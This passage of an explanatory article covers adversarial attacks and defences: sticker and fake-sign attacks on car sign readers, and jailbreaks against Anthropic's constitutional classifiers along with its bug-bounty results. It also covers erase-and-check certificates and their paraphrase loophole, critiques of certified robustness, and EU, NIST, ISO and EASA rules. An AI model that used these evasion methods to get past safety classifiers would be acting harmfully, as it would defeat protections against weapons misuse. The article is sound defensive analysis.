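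Success also varies with distance. An attack that always works at 19 of the 20 moments but has only a 20% chance at the last has an average success rate of 96%, yet it hides the sign from a car with a memory only 20% of the time. The graffiti stickers of 2017 failed to produce the intended reading in five of the 15 positions, four of which were 5 feet from the sign. In three of those four photographs, the network's top prediction was "stop". A car with a memory would have stored the sign at that point, but too late to brake. A good system-level test therefore has to record both whether and when the car detects a sign.

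Wang's team re-examined existing attacks using their metrics, and some results contradicted claims in the original papers. Wang told UC Irvine that the memory made it harder to hide a sign but "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

However, memory cannot explain every failure. It should help an attacker who is faking a sign, so any failed attempts to do that need another explanation. The most obvious is poor transfer from the substitute models. To separate the two causes, researchers would need the model's output for each frame, which a car does not normally show.

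### Attackers who know about the memory

In the 28 failures, existing attacks were tried on a few vehicle models without access to the system's internals, so a stronger attacker's results could be different. Eykholt and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's software to get a close approximation of its model. Wang's team did not have that kind of access, so their tests did not measure a white-box success rate.

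The attacks also predated the discovery that memory mattered. An attacker who knew this could optimise a hiding sticker for the moment when the sticker is most likely to fail, instead of for average success over many views. For a fake sign, the attacker could optimise for the one distance where the model is easiest to fool. Neither change would require a new kind of algorithm.

Misreading a sign also does not always lead to a driving error. Digital Trends pointed out that a car could check signs against its map or surroundings, and ignore an 80 mph limit on a residential street. A map might also contain a stop sign the camera missed. Such checks would not help with every sign, because temporary limits at roadworks may not be on the map. It is unclear how much they help in cars now on sale, since testing the sign reader alone does not measure how the car then drives.

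Some of the same researchers later worked on fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which uses text-to-image models to produce pictures from written descriptions. No manufacturer appears to have responded publicly to the NDSS results, and no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the tests on newer cars.

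Newer driving software may also be vulnerable to a different attack, in which a sign carries a written command for the AI to follow. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes research on this attack, which targets systems that interpret text as well as images. Carmakers increasingly want such systems to handle unusual situations on the road. The Drive did not yet consider the attack a danger to existing autonomous vehicles.

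## Classifiers that screen requests to language models

An attacker can also fool an AI system with text alone. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, but users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Some developers therefore add separate classifiers that check the model's input and output.

A classifier that screens requests to a language model labels text as harmful or harmless. A jailbreak that gets past it is an adversarial example, because a person would still recognise the request as harmful.

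The threat model is harder to define than it is for images, where a small norm budget approximates the requirement that a changed input look the same to a person. No norm measures whether two requests have the same meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a translation changes every word and keeps the meaning. Attackers also have no reason to make small changes or hide them from people. Their main constraint is that the changed request must still get a useful answer from the language model.

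### Written rules and synthetic data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic trained from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The constitution lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in each category. The developers then use software to translate and reword these examples and apply known jailbreaks to them. They add ordinary harmless text and train two language models as classifiers. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules and generate new data.

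The input classifier checks the request. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. It cannot take back text the user has already seen. In a test on 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, harmful content appeared before the cut-off in 1.17%.

### Tests of the first version

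Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 actively took part. They knew the system's design but could only send it queries, and they could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

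A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail as that model's. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and the best participant gave such answers to six across all their reports.

However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for normal use. Sharma and colleagues also think the grading overstated how useful many high-scoring answers were. But participants needed only half detail to earn their reward, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

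Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial protection could still matter. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a non-expert completes each with 95% probability given a fully detailed answer and 50% given half the detail. If the filters allow a full answer 60% of the time and half an answer otherwise, the chance of completing each step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all ten falls from 60% to 7%. The model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again, so it probably overstates the protection.

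Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and blocked far fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, these classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers had chosen the attacks in advance, so the tests did not show how well the classifiers would work against an attacker who kept adapting.

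In February 2025, people could try to break through eight levels of a public demonstration. The Decoder (2025), citing Anthropic's Jan Leike, reported that someone passed all eight after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, but Anthropic later reported that one participant or team had.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The smaller classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The effect on chemists was much larger than this average. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry to classify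 the questions correctly.

### A cheap first stage and a costlier second

The first version checked requests and responses separately, and testers found jailbreaks that exploited this separation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the request. This classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

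To save compute, they used a lightweight classifier to check all traffic and a more accurate one to check only what the first flagged. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier like the cat-and-dog model. Its inputs are activations, the internal numbers the language model computes as it processes text. Because the language model computes these anyway, running the probe takes very little extra computation. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

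Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a flag.

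The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more jailbreaks than either does alone.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it gets the model to answer all eight. Cost is relative to the older pair of filters.

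| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly uses much less compute than the old filters, adding about 1% by Anthropic's estimate. Whether it is more robust is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time if attempts succeed independently. The tests also differed in the language models being guarded, the rewards and the questions.

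Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Finding no universal jailbreaks in a reward programme guarantees little. Participants found none for the earlier two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two rates come from different tests, and the 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, including any requests that were harmful. In the more consistent comparison in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so chemists may still face refusals more often than the average rate.

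Jailbreaks that evade a filter can also make the language model's answers worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult GPQA questions correctly, but it scored 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks of the kind the old filters were vulnerable to. The size of the loss varies, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that degrade answers less.

### Evidence from outside the developer

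Anthropic ran these tests and reported the results itself, including the refusal rates and costs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests language models' safeguards, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But it also reported that its experts had needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart.

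In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker attributes such gains to targeted investment, including separate classifiers, rather than to more capable language models, which were only slightly harder to jailbreak. Robustness also varied with the subject, the company and the kind of access, so a result for biological misuse is weak evidence of protection against other misuse.

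Researchers who re-evaluated twelve published language-model defences in 2025 found that most failed once attackers adapted, as had happened with image defences.

### Erase-and-check

A certificate could end this cycle for a clearly defined set of changes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides one for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. The GARD programme partly funded the work.

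Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The defender chooses a number d, the most added tokens that the certificate should cover. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the procedure is:

1. Run the filter on the whole request.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the request if the filter flags any of these texts.

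Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds six tokens to the end. Deleting those six tokens leaves the original request, which the filter flags. This holds whatever tokens the attacker chooses, as long as there are no more than d of them.

If the attacker can put the added tokens elsewhere, the defender has to try more deletions. The table gives the number of texts to check for a request of n tokens, with an example in which an attacker has added 20 tokens to a 16-token request.

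| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check | n = 36, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every way of deleting up to d tokens | About 55 billion |

Kumar and colleagues used a small, fast filter, DistilBERT, on harmless requests averaging 14 tokens. Searching a request for one added block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while searching for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. The latter search would need nearly 10 billion checks on a 140-token request.

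The certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from only 120 requests, and a filter that misses 2% of harmful requests would still catch all 120 about 9% of the time.

Erase-and-check's certified accuracy does not fall as the defender allows for larger attacks, unlike an image classifier's. Instead, the filter must run more checks, which takes more computation and raises more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, erase-and-check would reject 2% of harmless requests with 21 checks and 41% with 531. Certified accuracy means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that flagged everything would score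 100%.

Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless requests. With one added block, the classifier wrongly rejected about 2% of harmless requests. But ChatGPT wrote those requests, on subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy. They are easy to tell apart from requests for help with bombs or fraud, whereas questions from working chemists would be harder.

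Attackers rarely want a harmless request to look harmful, so the method can reject a request on the basis of one flagged text, whereas randomised smoothing needs a majority of votes. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority-vote version that deletes up to 20 tokens could certify against at most 10 added tokens.

Faster versions of the method have no certificate. One that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts caught more than 90% of attacked requests, but the attack targeted only the underlying filter, so the test was not adaptive.

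The guarantee does not cover paraphrases, because deleting words cannot restore missing ones. Suppose a filter has to block the question "How do I reset the router?" If an attacker changes it to "How do I kindly reset the router?", deleting "kindly" recovers the original. If they write "How do I restore the router's factory settings?", no deletion can recover it, because "reset" is missing. The filter may still recognise the new question, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will. The same is true if the attacker replaces only one word, however large d is.

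Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself, such as rewording, for future work. A developer can only measure how often the filter catches the rewordings that testers have tried.

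## What a robustness certificate assures a user or regulator

Every certificate, like erase-and-check's guarantee, has limits that the word "certified" does not convey. Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and they warn that certificates may offer users "more security theater than actual security".

### The case against relying on certificates

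A certified radius, as Cullen and colleagues point out, is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. Researchers usually describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this is equivalent only if the model classified the starting input correctly. If a model mistakes a wolf for a husky, a valid certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees that the model will still answer "husky" after any change with a norm below 0.5.

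A classifier can have a certificate for every image and still be wrong about most of them. One example is a classifier that ignores its input and picks the same class with probability 0.75. Under randomised smoothing, a vote share of 0.75 gives a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.67σ. With σ at 0.5, every image gets a certified radius of about 0.34. The true radius is infinite, because no change to the image can affect the smoothed classifier's answer. But that answer is always the same class, so on a test set with ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten.

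An attacked input can also have a valid certificate. Suppose a picture of a cat has a certified radius of 0.5, and an attacker changes it by 1.2 to get the answer "dog". The altered picture may lie far enough inside the region that the model labels "dog" to have its own certified radius of 0.4. Both certificates are valid, because the change was larger than the first radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this kind of attack, using large changes to produce adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input.

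Certificates might even help an attacker. A radius of 0.5 means every smaller change will fail, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip those changes and search further out. After changing the image by 0.5, they could look up the certificate for the new image and skip ahead again. Cullen and colleagues, drawing on *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), argue that this gives an attacker an advantage they would lack against an uncertified model. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

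### How well the argument holds

Certified accuracy counts only the certified images that a model also classifies correctly. The constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, would therefore have a certified accuracy of 10%, although 100% of its inputs would have a certificate. The example shows that the share of inputs with a certificate can be misleading, but it doesn't undermine certified accuracy.

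In use, an operator can see how many answers are certified but not how many of those are wrong, because new images have no labels. Certified accuracy does not show this either. For example, the fixed-noise ImageNet classifier that Sun and colleagues tested with σ at 0.5 was right on 74.4% of images and wrong or abstained on the other 25.6%. It was both right and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 64.4%. If it gave a wrong but certified answer on all of the 25.6%, 28% of its certified answers would be wrong, so the real figure could be anywhere from zero to 28%. Testers have the labels, so they could easily publish it.

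Cullen and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that a certificate implies no inherent security. They accept that an attacker who stays within a certified budget cannot change the prediction. Such an attack therefore fails if the model classified the original input correctly.

A certificate for the received image also helps an operator who never sees the original. If the certificate covers the attacker's whole budget, the model gives the same class to every image within that distance, including the original, provided the attacker kept to the budget. The operator therefore gets the answer the model would have given without an attack, apart from the small chance of a sampling error in randomised smoothing. The table shows whether a certified answer is right in each case.

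| What the attacker did | Model right on the original | Model wrong on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Wrong |
| Changed the input within the budget | Right | Wrong, as it would have been anyway |
| Changed the input beyond the budget | Right or wrong | Right or wrong |

Cullen and colleagues go too far in arguing that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. Certificates cannot reveal tampering, but this weakness is not unique to them. NIST cites research showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them.

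An attacker within the budget can still remove an image's certificate, because changing an image by 0.5 can shorten its certified radius by as much as 0.5. An operator who accepts only images with a radius of at least 0.5 can therefore be sure of accepting an attacked image only if the original had a radius of at least 1.0. Sun and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified at 1.0 on 52.4% of images, 12 percentage points fewer than at 0.5. On the 12% of images that were correctly classified and certified at 0.5 but not at 1.0, its answer would stay correct under attack, but the operator might be unable to prove it and would then need a fallback, such as asking a person.

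The warning about published certificates applies only to attacks beyond the certified radius, because no adversarial example exists within it. An attacker with full access to the model can also compute the certificates, so keeping them secret helps only against attackers who know less. Secrecy also makes the developer's claims harder for outsiders to check.

The choice of norm is a more serious problem. An ℓ2 certificate covers very little against an ℓ∞ attacker, and vice versa. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on one pixel value. That is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little to users who don't know how far apart the images in their own data are. The ball of radius 2 around an image might contain many other unaltered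 images or none.

The hardest claim to judge is that people who read the word "guarantee" will neglect other security measures. The main support for it is an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that can be used as advertising. The worry is plausible, but only a study of people who deploy certified models could confirm it.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had already made a fuller case for certificates. It treats resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and argues that certificates end the cycle of defences and new attacks. It also suggests that robustness may not have to reduce accuracy, whereas NIST calls the trade-off between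 the two inherent. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Cullen and colleagues.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a certificate can meet a minimum requirement and still fall far short of security. Cullen and colleagues are still right that certificates do not protect users from a model's ordinary mistakes or from an attacker who changes the input by more than the certified limit, and an operator can seldom rule out either.

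### Mathematical certificates and official certification

"Certification" also has an older meaning, approval by an authority, which adds to the risk of confusion. A mathematical certificate is a proof about one model's answers near one input. When an authority certifies an aircraft or a medical device, it accepts evidence about the whole product, usually including how the maker designed it and will maintain it. A classifier could have certificates for thousands of images without any authority having approved it, and an authority could approve a system that has no mathematical certificates, based on tests and other safeguards.

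Cullen and colleagues suggest that a small organisation may be able to satisfy an auditor just by recording its robustness certificates. For larger organisations, they expect certificates to be one input to continuous risk management, alongside rules, screening software and human operators.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Under the EU's 2026 Omnibus amendments, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU safety laws for products such as machinery and medical devices.

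The article describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, but only "where appropriate". A certificate could be evidence of prevention, but it would not meet a need for detection or response because it cannot show whether an attack has happened.

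Differences in terminology can also mislead developers. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page associates adversarial examples with cybersecurity, and lists resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults separately. Machine-learning researchers generally use "robustness" for both, and distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A developer who looked for adversarial examples only under the Act's robustness requirement could miss the relevant duty.

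Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require mathematical certificates or define an appropriate level of robustness. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail, and a developer who follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In 2025, while these standards were still being developed, Nolte and colleagues identified shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, partly to inform that work. Without a finished standard that specifies a test, a developer has to choose and justify an appropriate level of robustness.

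### NIST, ISO/IEC and aviation guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences comes closest to endorsing certified methods. It lists randomised smoothing and formal verification, along with adversarial training, as the three main classes of defence that "have proven to be resilient" against evasion. NIST also acknowledges that smoothing certifies only some test images, that formal verification scales poorly, and that robustness can conflict with guarantees of fairness. It considers building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

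The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a standard on formal verification, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It explains how to select and apply formal methods, from designing a system to monitoring it in operation. Under the standard, a developer must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property to prove. Comparisons between networks are valid only if the networks do the same task and are tested with the same inputs and objective.

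ISO/IEC distinguish local from global robustness. A local property might be that a picture of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers only that picture. A global property covers all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to specify when each input has a meaning, such as a distance or speed in a collision-avoidance network, than when the inputs are pixels.

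The standard's criterion for stability (keeping the same output when the input changes) requires the developer to know already what the output should be, so the missing-label problem also arises here for image classifiers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out objectives for machine learning in a March 2024 concept paper. Under one of them, a company seeking approval should verify that its model is robust in adverse conditions, using test cases that include fog, snow and adversarial inputs. EASA expects formal methods to be a promising way to do this, but considers them "limited to local evaluations" given the current state of research.

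EASA also suggests using formal methods to find adversarial inputs, adding them to the training data and retraining the model. The results for deepfake detectors suggest that such retraining may not help on new data.

Preparing a trained model for aircraft hardware can change its arithmetic or simplify its structure, so a proof about the original model may no longer hold. In its concept paper, EASA asks companies to verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties they need, and expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones.

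EASA's concept paper is not definitive guidance, and the agency is still developing the rules that will follow it. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. In June 2026, it published a proposed new issue of the concept paper for comment, which would extend the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

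Article 15, NIST's discussion of evasion defences, ISO/IEC's stability criterion and EASA's 2024 robustness objective set no numerical threshold, such as a minimum certified radius or minimum certified accuracy. A single number would be hard to justify across systems that face attacks as different as slight pixel changes and printed patches. EASA (2026) instead told a conference of aviation authorities that assurance effort should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system.
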